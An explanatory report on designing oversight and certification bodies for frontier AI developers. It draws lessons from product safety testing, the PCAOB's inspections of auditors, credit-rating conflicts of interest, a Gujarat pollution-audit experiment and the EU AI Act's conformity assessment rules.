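# Oversight bodies for dominant AI firms and the certification of AI systems

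## What oversight bodies do, and which AI firms they would oversee

An oversight body is a public or private organization that monitors a company or an industry from the outside and can act on what it finds. Auditors, testing laboratories, competition authorities and licensing agencies are examples. Most of the bodies meant to oversee the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are very new or have only been proposed. Lawmakers, researchers and the companies themselves have put forward many designs. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys the American ones, including state and federal bills, executive actions and industry schemes. Nearly all of these designs borrow terms from older industries, where they have fairly exact meanings.

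### The vocabulary

A standard is a written specification of what a product, process or organization must do or be. Specialists call checking against a standard "conformity assessment". *Conformity assessment* (2020), a common source of definitions from the international standards organizations ISO and IEC, classifies these checks by who performs them. A manufacturer testing its own goods is a first party, and a buyer testing them is a second party. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the goods as a user. A consultant whom the manufacturer hires and controls still counts as a first party. People in AI policy use "third-party assessment" more loosely, for nearly any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify a model, and some of those outsiders might not meet the ISO/IEC definition.

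In an audit, auditors gather information about a firm or product, judge it against requirements set beforehand, and normally issue a signed report. Certification is a third party's formal statement that the firm or product meets the requirements. Accreditation is an authority's statement that a certifier is competent and impartial enough to certify. None of these has legal force by itself. ISO/IEC note that the assurance in such statements "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", so a law or contract has to attach consequences to the certificate.

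A rating grades firms or products on a scale but has no pass mark with legal effect, so a reader can act on a low grade or ignore it. A license is permission from the state to do something otherwise illegal, and the state can revoke it. Under supervision, an authority monitors the same firms year after year and can demand their records, order changes, or impose penalties.

### A worked example: the hair dryer

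A plugged-in hair dryer that falls into a bath can kill. Since 1987 the US standard for household dryers, UL 859, has required a device that cuts the current when this happens, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Standards for Hair Dryers Put Safety Measures in Place to Prevent Electrocution*. UL Standards & Engagement is a private standards organization that leaves the wording to a technical committee with members from industry, academia, government and retail. Only committee members vote on proposals, but other interested parties can comment. The organization cites 91 deaths associated with hair dryers between 1984 and 1990, and one between 1998 and 2004. The US electrical code has required similar cut-offs in new and renovated bathrooms since 1975, which probably explains some of the fall in deaths but is unlikely to explain all of so steep a fall.

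Private laboratories do the testing. For workplace equipment, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a US federal agency, decides which laboratories qualify. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants*, a laboratory must be competent and completely independent of the manufacturers and the employers who use the products. A manufacturer asks one or more laboratories for a price, submits samples, and may put the laboratory's mark on the product if it passes. OSHA doesn't write the test standards or test products itself. It assesses laboratories before recognizing them, then audits them regularly and requires them to apply for renewal every five years. OSHA calls this process "recognition", but it serves the same function as accreditation.

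A different agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), handles recalls. CPSC's *Hand Supported Hair Dryers* explains that the agency's rule classes any hand-held dryer without the immersion protection described in the UL standards as a "substantial product hazard". The rule thereby gives public force to a text written by a private committee. The Commission can order the manufacturer, distributor or retailer to offer a repair, a replacement or a refund, and the law bars imports of the product. However, the rule does not trigger any requirement to test or certify a dryer before sale. On December 3, 2026, CPSC's *Yucenan Recalls Sonew Hair Dryers Due to Risk of Serious Injury* announced the recall of about 1,000 dryers without the protection, which had sold on Amazon for around $30 each during September and October. Nobody had reported an injury, but buyers could get a refund after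 cutting the cord and sending a photograph.

Even the Commission's power to order a recall is limited. It generally has to hold a hearing first, and the company can then go to court, so in most cases the Commission negotiates a voluntary recall, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*. The law also requires the Commission to defer to voluntary standards, mostly written by industry, unless they would not reduce the risk adequately or too few firms would follow them.

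The first obstacle to applying this arrangement to AI is setting the standard. Anyone with a basin of water and the right instruments can test whether a dryer cuts its current, but AI has few tests like that. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system after its release. There is also little agreement on what the key risks are. An accreditation scheme for AI assessors would have to certify competence in methods that assessors are still developing.

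### Three jobs for new AI bodies

Proposals for AI oversight give new bodies three different jobs: watching market power, rating or certifying systems, and countering adversarial AI.

Market power is a concern when a firm can act largely without regard to rivals and customers. Competition law calls this dominance and has tests for it. *The three challenges of AI regulation*, a 2023 Brookings commentary, traces the problem to the older technology platforms. These companies had gathered huge stores of personal data and built the computing capacity to run their original services. They could use both for AI, while newcomers had neither.

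Rating and certification assess an AI system and how its developer runs it. A developer's market power does not determine whether its model is safe, since even a small firm with no market power can build a dangerous one.

Adversarial AI covers attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with training data or stealing a model, and the hostile use of AI against other people. Voice fraud is an example of hostile use. Brookings cites a warning from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, that a scammer needs as little as three seconds of recorded speech to imitate a relative on the telephone. In this job the opponent is usually someone other than the developer, who may be the victim or may have supplied the tool unintentionally.

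One firm can need all three kinds of oversight. Suppose a large share of hospitals and banks run software built on a single developer's model. They cannot leave without rebuilding their systems, which gives the developer market power. A flaw in the model would reach all of them at once, so somebody should test the model beforehand. The model is also worth stealing or sabotaging because so much depends on it. All three problems grow with the firm's success, which makes it tempting to give them all to one agency.

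The jobs conflict, though, and the best-documented conflict is between certification and competition. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI, and the president of Microsoft backed the idea within days. Altman's request was one of the early calls for what became known as an "FDA for AI". Brookings found it unsurprising that companies already ahead would favor licenses. A license adds costs for every challenger and shifts competition from the market to a government office, where large companies have more influence. A body with both jobs would therefore weaken competition a little each time it raised safety standards, and would have a reason to lower them whenever it wanted new entrants.

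Another reason countering attackers fits badly with certification is that a security agency depends on companies to report break-ins quickly and in confidence. If the same agency can withdraw their certificates, the companies' lawyers will want a say in what gets reported. Certification also works better when its findings are published, but publishing the details of an unrepaired weakness would help attackers.

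The case for a single body is that people who understand frontier systems are scarce, and all three jobs need some of the same evidence from inside the same companies. Brookings, though doubtful about licenses, wanted a single expert digital agency with AI as a central task, because it expected existing agencies to treat AI as an addition to their older duties. Separate bodies that share evidence but decide independently might keep most of the benefit of a single body, but only if the law said plainly what they may share, because a company that expects its security reports to reach a competition authority will write them differently.

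### The leading firms in late 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. The two largest independent ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post of November 26, values each at well over a trillion dollars. Anyone designing an oversight body needs to consider more companies than these two, although Parekh describes the frontier as a two-horse race. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), a September open letter on outside evaluators from more than 100 researchers and practitioners, points to statements by five executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and Elon Musk, whose companies develop the Grok models. Google and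 Microsoft can pay for AI out of much older businesses, so their AI revenue alone understates their position.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have still grown remarkably fast. They are usually measured by run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by late August. OpenAI's had roughly tripled in a year, to over $40 billion. Anthropic's reportedly rose from $1 billion at the beginning of 2025 to $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Anthropic later reported about $81 billion for October 31 in a filing with the US securities regulator, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh puts OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion in November, but this figure is less certain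 and would mean very fast growth since August.

These figures are mixed evidence on market power. Anthropic's revenue went from a small fraction of its rival's to well above it in under two years, which does not fit an entrenched monopoly. But entering the market is expensive. The same filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, and Anthropic expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. The total is about eleven times the company's annualized revenue. Few companies could sign contracts on that scale, so two firms can compete fiercely while hardly any others can enter.

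### Six questions to ask of any design

Oversight bodies with similar names can differ in almost every important respect: which firms or systems they cover, who sets the standard, who checks compliance, who pays, what access the checker gets, and what happens after a bad finding.

Certification rules for electrical goods apply by type of product. OSHA requires certification for 39 types, and its rules bind the employer who uses the product because the agency has no authority over the manufacturer. US bills and laws on AI usually set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, most often more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer can tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. But computation is only a proxy for capability, and a model trained more efficiently can be just as capable and escape the rules.

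The choice of who sets the standard in AI is often between an outside body and the developer. Many developers publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out their own rules for finding and reducing catastrophic risks from their models. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can establish whether the company followed its rules, but not whether those rules are good enough.

It is hard to separate who checks an AI system from who pays for the check. Safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations that the companies produce or on assessors that they pick, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which proposes a central organization to accredit and fund evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks for less. It says that developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other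 significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds. It would still allow a flat fee from the developer. Makers of electrical goods also pay their testing laboratories, but a federal agency audits those laboratories, and a laboratory that is lenient with its customers risks losing its recognition. Without such an agency, an AI evaluator's main protection against pressure from a developer is its reputation, and the developer can hire a different evaluator the next year.

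What evaluators can find depends on their access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the research organization GovAI, observes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models before release, through external interfaces. Such tests can show how a model responds to customers' prompts, but not how the developer uses the model internally, what permissions its AI agents have there, or whether anyone is watching them. GovAI therefore recommends "embedded" assessment, in which evaluators would have access like an employee's to internal systems, staff and documents, work inside the company continuously, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The heads of several frontier companies have committed to hosting such assessments. GovAI lists seven open design questions, including how long evaluators stay, what they may disclose, and whom they can alert when something is wrong.

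A bad finding can lead to anything from no consequence to an order to stop. A private certifier can suspend or withdraw its certificate, which hurts a firm only if customers or insurers value the certificate or the law gives it weight. A published report puts pressure on a firm by embarrassing it. A regulator may be able to impose a fine or force a product off the market, though the hair-dryer case suggests that even then regulators do much of their work by negotiating. Good findings also have consequences, especially if a law rewards them with lighter treatment in court. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

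## Audit regulators and credit-rating agencies in finance

Every company that sells shares to the US public must pay an outside firm to audit its published accounts. Companies that sell bonds usually pay for the ratings on them too. Finance therefore has decades of experience with auditors and raters who depend on the companies they assess, and people designing oversight for AI often draw on it. They usually cite credit-rating agencies as a warning, but some want to copy the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors.

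### Why Congress created an inspector of auditors

Enron, an energy-trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen would have risked losing much more than the audit fee by objecting. Andersen also audited WorldCom, a telephone company whose accounting fraud came out in June 2002. Until then, the accounting profession had mostly regulated itself, with the large firms reviewing one another's work.

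In July 2002 the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, which restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board is a nonprofit corporation outside the government, and its staff are not federal employees, so it can pay salaries close to those in the private sector. Exactly two of its five full-time members must be, or have been, certified accountants, and none of the five may share in an audit firm's profits.

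The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, appoints the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and approves the board's rules and budget. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act originally let the SEC remove a member only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, so a new SEC majority can replace the whole board.

### Registration, inspection and punishment

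A firm must register with the board before it can legally issue an audit report on a listed company. It has to list its clients, what each pays for auditing and for other services, and every accountant who works on the audits. It also has to agree to hand over any documents or testimony the board asks for, and it stays registered only as long as it cooperates. AI evaluators, by contrast, generally have to negotiate access with each developer.

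The board writes the auditing standards or adopts them from professional groups. The act requires auditors to keep their working papers for at least seven years, so an inspector can reconstruct an audit long after it ended. It also requires a second partner to approve each report. Each year the board inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. The board chooses which audits to examine.

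A firm has 30 days to contest a draft PCAOB inspection report before the board, and up to 30 more to ask the SEC to review the final report. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, writes in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that no other US regulator with inspection powers has to publish a report on every inspection of this kind. Some criticisms of a firm's internal quality control remain confidential.

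Serious findings can lead to a formal investigation, then to fines or the loss of registration. The board completed 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, an average of less than half a million dollars per action. A large audit firm probably worries less about the fine than about losing clients who read about it.

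### Who pays the board

Listed companies and brokers pay most of the PCAOB's costs through an annual accounting support fee. The audit firms pay only registration and annual fees to cover the cost of processing their paperwork. FINRA, the self-regulator for brokers, is instead funded by the industry it regulates. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) puts the 2026 budget at $362.1 million and the support fee at $306.0 million, of which listed companies owe $280.3 million and brokers and dealers the rest.

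Because of the fee, the board doesn't have to ask Congress for money each year, but it still needs the SEC's permission to spend. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes a process that began in March 2025, when the board provided a written outlook. The SEC then gave budget guidance, reviewed a preliminary budget, sent it back with a letter, and approved the budget the following January. The White House budget office also decided that automatic federal spending cuts applied to the board's 2026 budget, although the board is legally a private corporation.

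The 2002 act moved the choice of auditor from a company's executives to a committee of its directors, but the company still pays the auditor, which leaves the auditor with a conflict of interest. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The PCAOB instead tries to deter auditors from giving in to the conflict.

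### What the inspections find

The most closely watched number is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency. Inspectors record one when they believe the auditor signed an opinion on the accounts, the company's financial controls or both without enough evidence to support it. A deficiency does not mean the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, also warns in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) against treating the findings as a full assessment of a firm. The rate is a poor estimate for all audits because inspectors look for risky ones.

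PCAOB staff examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms in 2025, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). The Big Four in the table are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which together audit companies worth about 80% of the US stock market.

| Audit firms | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
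| Big Four, US | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |

Size alone does not explain the differences. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports deficiency rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, the other two large US network firms. Audits of brokerage firms did worst, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of those they selected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). After more than two decades of inspections, many auditors still sign opinions they cannot fully support.

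The Big Four's reported improvement may overstate the real one. Kramer, who spent 12 years in the board's general counsel's office, points out that the rate was 26% in both 2022 and 2023. Extending the earlier trend would have given 14% to 17% for 2025, depending on the starting year. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%. Inspectors looked at 64 audits per firm, and Kramer puts the odds that chance explains EY's latest drop at 1 in 6,000. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the drop could still reflect more lenient inspection rather than better auditing.

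Kramer suspects that inspections have become softer, partly because of the dates on the reports. A year earlier, all four firms' reports had the same February date, but this time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. One possible explanation is that firms persuaded the board to remove findings its staff had proposed. The board's new chair is a retired EY auditor, and Kramer wants to know whether the chair stepped aside from decisions about EY. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post describes this as speculation about a confidential process.

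However, preliminary findings had already pointed to better audits in 2025, as Flook notes, and the new chair took office only in February 2026, so late changes to the reports are unlikely to explain the whole fall in rates. Rates also dropped steeply at smaller US firms, which have much less political influence. This is evidence against favoritism toward the Big Four, but it is consistent with a general loosening. The chair told Jha's publication that the board was still working out what had produced the results. An AI oversight body that published pass rates would have the same difficulty interpreting them, since a rising rate can mean safer systems or easier tests.

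### Attempts to abolish the board, and its position in 2026

In spring 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that would have moved the PCAOB's duties to the SEC within a year of enactment (Accounting Today, *House tax bill includes provision eliminating PCAOB*). A Senate draft in June would also have abolished the board, and would have prevented the SEC from raising fees to pay for the extra work (Bloomberg Government, *Senate GOP Plan Erases Audit Board, Curbs SEC Oversight Fees*, 2025). The Senate then dropped the provision, and the final law left the board in place.

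Accounting Today's *White House proposes folding PCAOB into SEC by 2022* quotes a budget document, older than this bill, that said merging the PCAOB into the SEC would remove duplicate powers and put the PCAOB's fees under annual appropriations. That is a fair point about accountability, since voters can't easily restrain a body that can charge companies without asking the legislature.

Opponents made a more practical case. Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, warned that inspections could be disrupted for years while the SEC built a new program. In Thomson Reuters' *Former Board Members Speak Out Against Legislative Effort to Eliminate PCAOB*, former members added that the board had negotiated agreements to inspect auditors abroad, including one with China in 2022. The SEC had no such agreements, and if it could not negotiate its own in time, US exchanges might have to delist many foreign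 companies.

The board survived, but the SEC remade it. Williams had left by July 2025, and in early 2026 the SEC installed a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members. Only one member of the old board stayed. The 2026 budget was 9.4% below the previous year's and cut the chair's pay by 52%. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes a statement in which SEC chairman Paul Atkins defended close control of the budget by likening the support fee to a tax on companies. The fee had protected the board from Congress's annual budget fights but left it dependent on the SEC, which approves the fee.

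Logothetis wants inspectors to use audit firms' own internal assessments to find risky clients, and says the board might then inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This would make better use of a smaller staff, but a firm with weak internal checks could unintentionally direct inspectors away from its worst work.

### Credit-rating agencies and the issuer-pays problem

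A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, with triple-A at the top. Investors used to buy ratings by subscription. Around 1970 the large agencies began charging the company or bank that issued the bond instead, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. The issuer also chooses the agency. Regulators had written ratings into their rules, for example by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so a good rating was valuable to an issuer even if investors doubted it.

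The conflict became most serious in mortgage securities. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and sell claims on the repayments in layers. The lowest layers took the first losses, so the top ones could earn a triple-A rating even if many of the loans were weak, as long as the agency did not expect too many to fail at once. A few banks arranged a large share of these deals. They could show a draft to several agencies and hire the one that offered the most favorable rating.

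In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel set up by Congress, reported on Moody's, one of the three big rating agencies. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006, 83% were eventually downgraded. The figure does not explain why the ratings failed. One reason is that the agencies' models assumed house prices would not fall across the whole country at once, and an honest agency using such a model would have failed too.

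Comparisons in which only the incentive differs give better evidence on the conflict of interest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) summarize two in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored existing deals judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with new business, and the size of the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

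Congress required credit-rating agencies to register with the SEC in 2006 and tightened oversight after the financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an SEC office for credit ratings, which examines each registered agency every year and publishes a summary of its findings. Agencies must keep sales staff out of rating decisions and disclose their track records. The act also required federal regulators to remove ratings from their own rules. The SEC can fine an agency or revoke its registration, but the law forbids it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. This makes it weaker in one important respect than the PCAOB, which decides how auditors must work.

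In 2010 the Senate voted to create a board that would assign a credit-rating agency to each new structured security, such as one backed by mortgages, instead of letting the issuer choose. The final law replaced the board with a study, and the SEC left the choice with issuers. New York's attorney general had obtained a smaller change in 2008, when the agencies agreed to charge for their work up front so that a bank could no longer collect several opinions and pay only for the one it liked.

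### When it pays to pass a bad client

Simple arithmetic explains why these reforms might or might not work. An auditor who cares only about money will pass a bad client when

fee at stake > chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that an auditor discovers a client's claims are false. Failing the client would cost the auditor $10 million in future fees. Passing it carries a 5% chance of being found out, which would cost $60 million in fines, lawsuits and lost business. The expected cost of passing the client is therefore 5% of $60 million, or $3 million, which is $7 million less than the cost of failing it.

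An oversight body could raise the chance of detection to 20%. The expected penalty would then be $12 million, which would make honesty more profitable. Quadrupling the penalty to $240 million has the same effect in theory, but a small audit firm would go bankrupt long before it paid that much, so the larger penalty would deter it less than the calculation implies. The remaining option is to stop the auditor's fee from depending on its findings. If someone other than the client picks the auditor and pays a fixed amount whatever the report says, the auditor loses no money by failing the client, and the original expected penalty of $3 million is more than enough to keep it honest.

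PCAOB inspections and fines affect the right-hand side of the inequality, as does most of the SEC's supervision of rating agencies. But auditors may not calculate like this. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. If that is right, separating auditors from clients matters even more, because penalties do little to deter a bias that auditors don't notice.

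### The Gujarat experiment

The same paper reports a test in which a regulator changed both sides of the inequality. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened even though auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

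Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half in a new system for two years. For these plants:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900 at the time), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, without warning and typically within two weeks.
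- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced re-checks at a sample of them, which let the researchers measure how accurate ordinary auditors' readings were. In 29% of cases, an auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true one was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading within the limit.

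Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. When the researchers compared each firm's reports across the two groups, the firms still reported more truthfully under the new system, which gave them a reason to. The improvement therefore did not come simply from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall relative to how much readings vary. The dirtiest plants cut the most. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, including cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, and honest reports now exposed the dirtiest plants to those penalties.

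Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but they expect the parts to depend on each other. For instance, a generous flat fee without re-checks would leave room for bribes, and re-checks without random assignment would let an auditor keep profiting from a reputation for leniency. The reform also didn't address plants that filed no audit, around 30% in both groups. The researchers raised the money for the central pool for the study, but a permanent version would need a levy, and the PCAOB's support fee is a workable model for one.

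### What Gujarat does not show about AI

The paper cautions that its findings may not apply to other industries or countries, and AI differs from factory pollution in ways that matter for this design. The re-checks worked because a second engineer could measure the same outlet with the same kind of instrument a few days later and expect a similar reading. Two competent teams testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities may get different results because they wrote different prompts or gave the model different tools. Paying evaluators for agreeing with a re-check could then reward them for copying the re-checker's method, and it would give them little reason to look for dangers nobody had thought of.

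Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, doing fairly standard work at small and medium-sized plants. There are few frontier developers and few organizations able to evaluate them. An evaluator who works inside one developer, as GovAI recommends, might need months to understand its systems, and frequent reassignment would waste much of that knowledge. An outside body could still choose and pay the evaluator without drawing lots every year, but nobody tested that arrangement in Gujarat.

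The law also already set pollution limits, and the regulator was willing to enforce them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether honest reports would change a developer's behavior where no law defines an unacceptable result, or where the only consequence is bad publicity.

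## Standards bodies and the European Union's certification of AI systems

AI has few legal limits comparable to Gujarat's pollution limits, but standards bodies and the European Union are trying to write some. Standards bodies publish voluntary specifications. The European Union went further in 2024 with the AI Act, which will require certain AI systems to meet safety requirements before anyone sells them in Europe. Outside assessors have only a small role in the act, because most makers of high-risk systems will assess their own systems and nobody will certify the general-purpose models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

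### What a management-system certificate proves

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it specifies how an organization should run its AI work, not how well a model must perform. The organization has to set an AI policy, assign responsibility for it, assess risks and effects on people, and choose controls to address them. It also has to audit itself and fix the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organization can leave some out if it explains why.

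A company that wants a certificate hires a certifier, who reviews its documents, interviews staff and samples records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the certifiers. For about a year and a half before that, companies could buy ISO/IEC 42001 certificates although no international standard defined what an AI certifier had to know. According to ISO (2025), the new standard builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for anyone who certifies management systems. *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), published by the British standards organization BSI, describes AI management systems as "a new certification market" that needs its own competence criteria.

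National accreditors can use ISO/IEC 42006 to decide which certifiers are competent, as iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025) notes. Each EU country has a single accreditation body, a nonprofit public authority that assesses and monitors private certifiers. In the United States, private accreditors do this work. Certifiers can also operate without accreditation, so customers should ask who, if anyone, accredited the certifier.

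An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a company has working procedures for managing AI, not that any particular model is safe. Suppose a developer finds that its model could help someone attack a power grid. Managers record the risk, make someone responsible for it, and decide to accept it. An auditor could confirm that they followed the procedure, because the standard sets no level of risk at which a company must keep a model off the market. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's products or offices.

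Auditors of management systems may not be able to judge an AI model. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026), by four researchers at Germany's accreditation body, points out that accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 doesn't establish competence to assess technical systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, but auditors who follow it still examine the management system. International standards for assessing AI systems themselves are less advanced. In July 2026, ISO/IEC 42007, on schemes for assessing AI systems, and a series on testing AI were still under development, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government.

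The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, doesn't issue certificates for AI. Its AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, is voluntary guidance under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A company can say it follows the framework without anyone checking. Like the hair-dryer standard, the framework can gain legal force if lawmakers refer to it. A 2025 Texas law, for example, gives companies a defense in some cases if they follow NIST's guidance on generative AI. NIST also houses CAISI, the government unit that tests AI models.

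### Hiring software under the AI Act

A company that wants to sell software in Europe that ranks job applicants by their résumés must first work out whether the software is high-risk. The AI Act applies this label to some AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, and to a list of sensitive uses in Annex III, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Hiring software is on the list. A company can avoid the label if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must document that judgment and register the system. This exception does not apply to software that profiles people, and software that ranks applicants almost certainly does.

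The company must then meet requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system, with documented procedures for building, testing and monitoring its product. If it built the software on another firm's model, it will need that firm's help with some of the evidence. The act requires the two firms to agree in writing on information and technical access, and amendments in 2026 added fines for breaking this rule.

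Most of these requirements are general. For example, training data must be sufficiently representative, but the act gives no formula for measuring this. The details are supposed to come from European standards, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC to write. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it reviews each finished standard and, if the standard reflects the law accurately, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. Lawyers call a standard from this process "harmonized". A company that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence against this. Following the standard is optional, but a company that chooses another method has to prove that it works.

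The next step is the assessment, which the company's own staff carry out for hiring software. They check the quality management system, examine the technical documentation, and verify that the development process matches the documentation. Under the act, no outside assessor takes part at this stage, even if the relevant standards are missing.

If the company concludes that its software complies, it signs a declaration, registers the system in an EU database and adds the CE mark, which can be digital. The mark is the maker's own claim that the product meets EU law, though a buyer might take it as evidence of independent testing. When a notified body has taken part in the assessment, its identification number appears next to the mark, but the hiring software would have no such number.

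National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules after products go on sale. They can demand documents and, under certain conditions, source code, and can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a product. Fines for breaking the high-risk requirements can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. The company must monitor its software in use, report serious incidents, and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The software may therefore have ranked thousands of applicants before any outsider examines it, and that first outsider may be an official following up a complaint.

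### Which systems need an outside assessor

A notified body is an assessor that an EU country has designated to check products under EU law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, an annotated copy of the relevant provision, shows how few AI systems will definitely need one:

| Type of AI | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring and education | The maker |
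| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonized standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker prefers |
| Biometric systems where standards are missing or the maker follows only part of them | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum use |
| AI in products whose own safety law requires an outside assessor | A notified body |
| AI in products whose own safety law waives the outside assessor for makers who follow standards | The maker, if it also follows standards covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system |
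| General-purpose models | Nobody certifies them |

The biometric category covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by physical traits or infer their emotions. Once the standards are complete, outside assessment will be optional for many of these systems. This is reasonable if the standards are precise enough for makers to test their own systems honestly.

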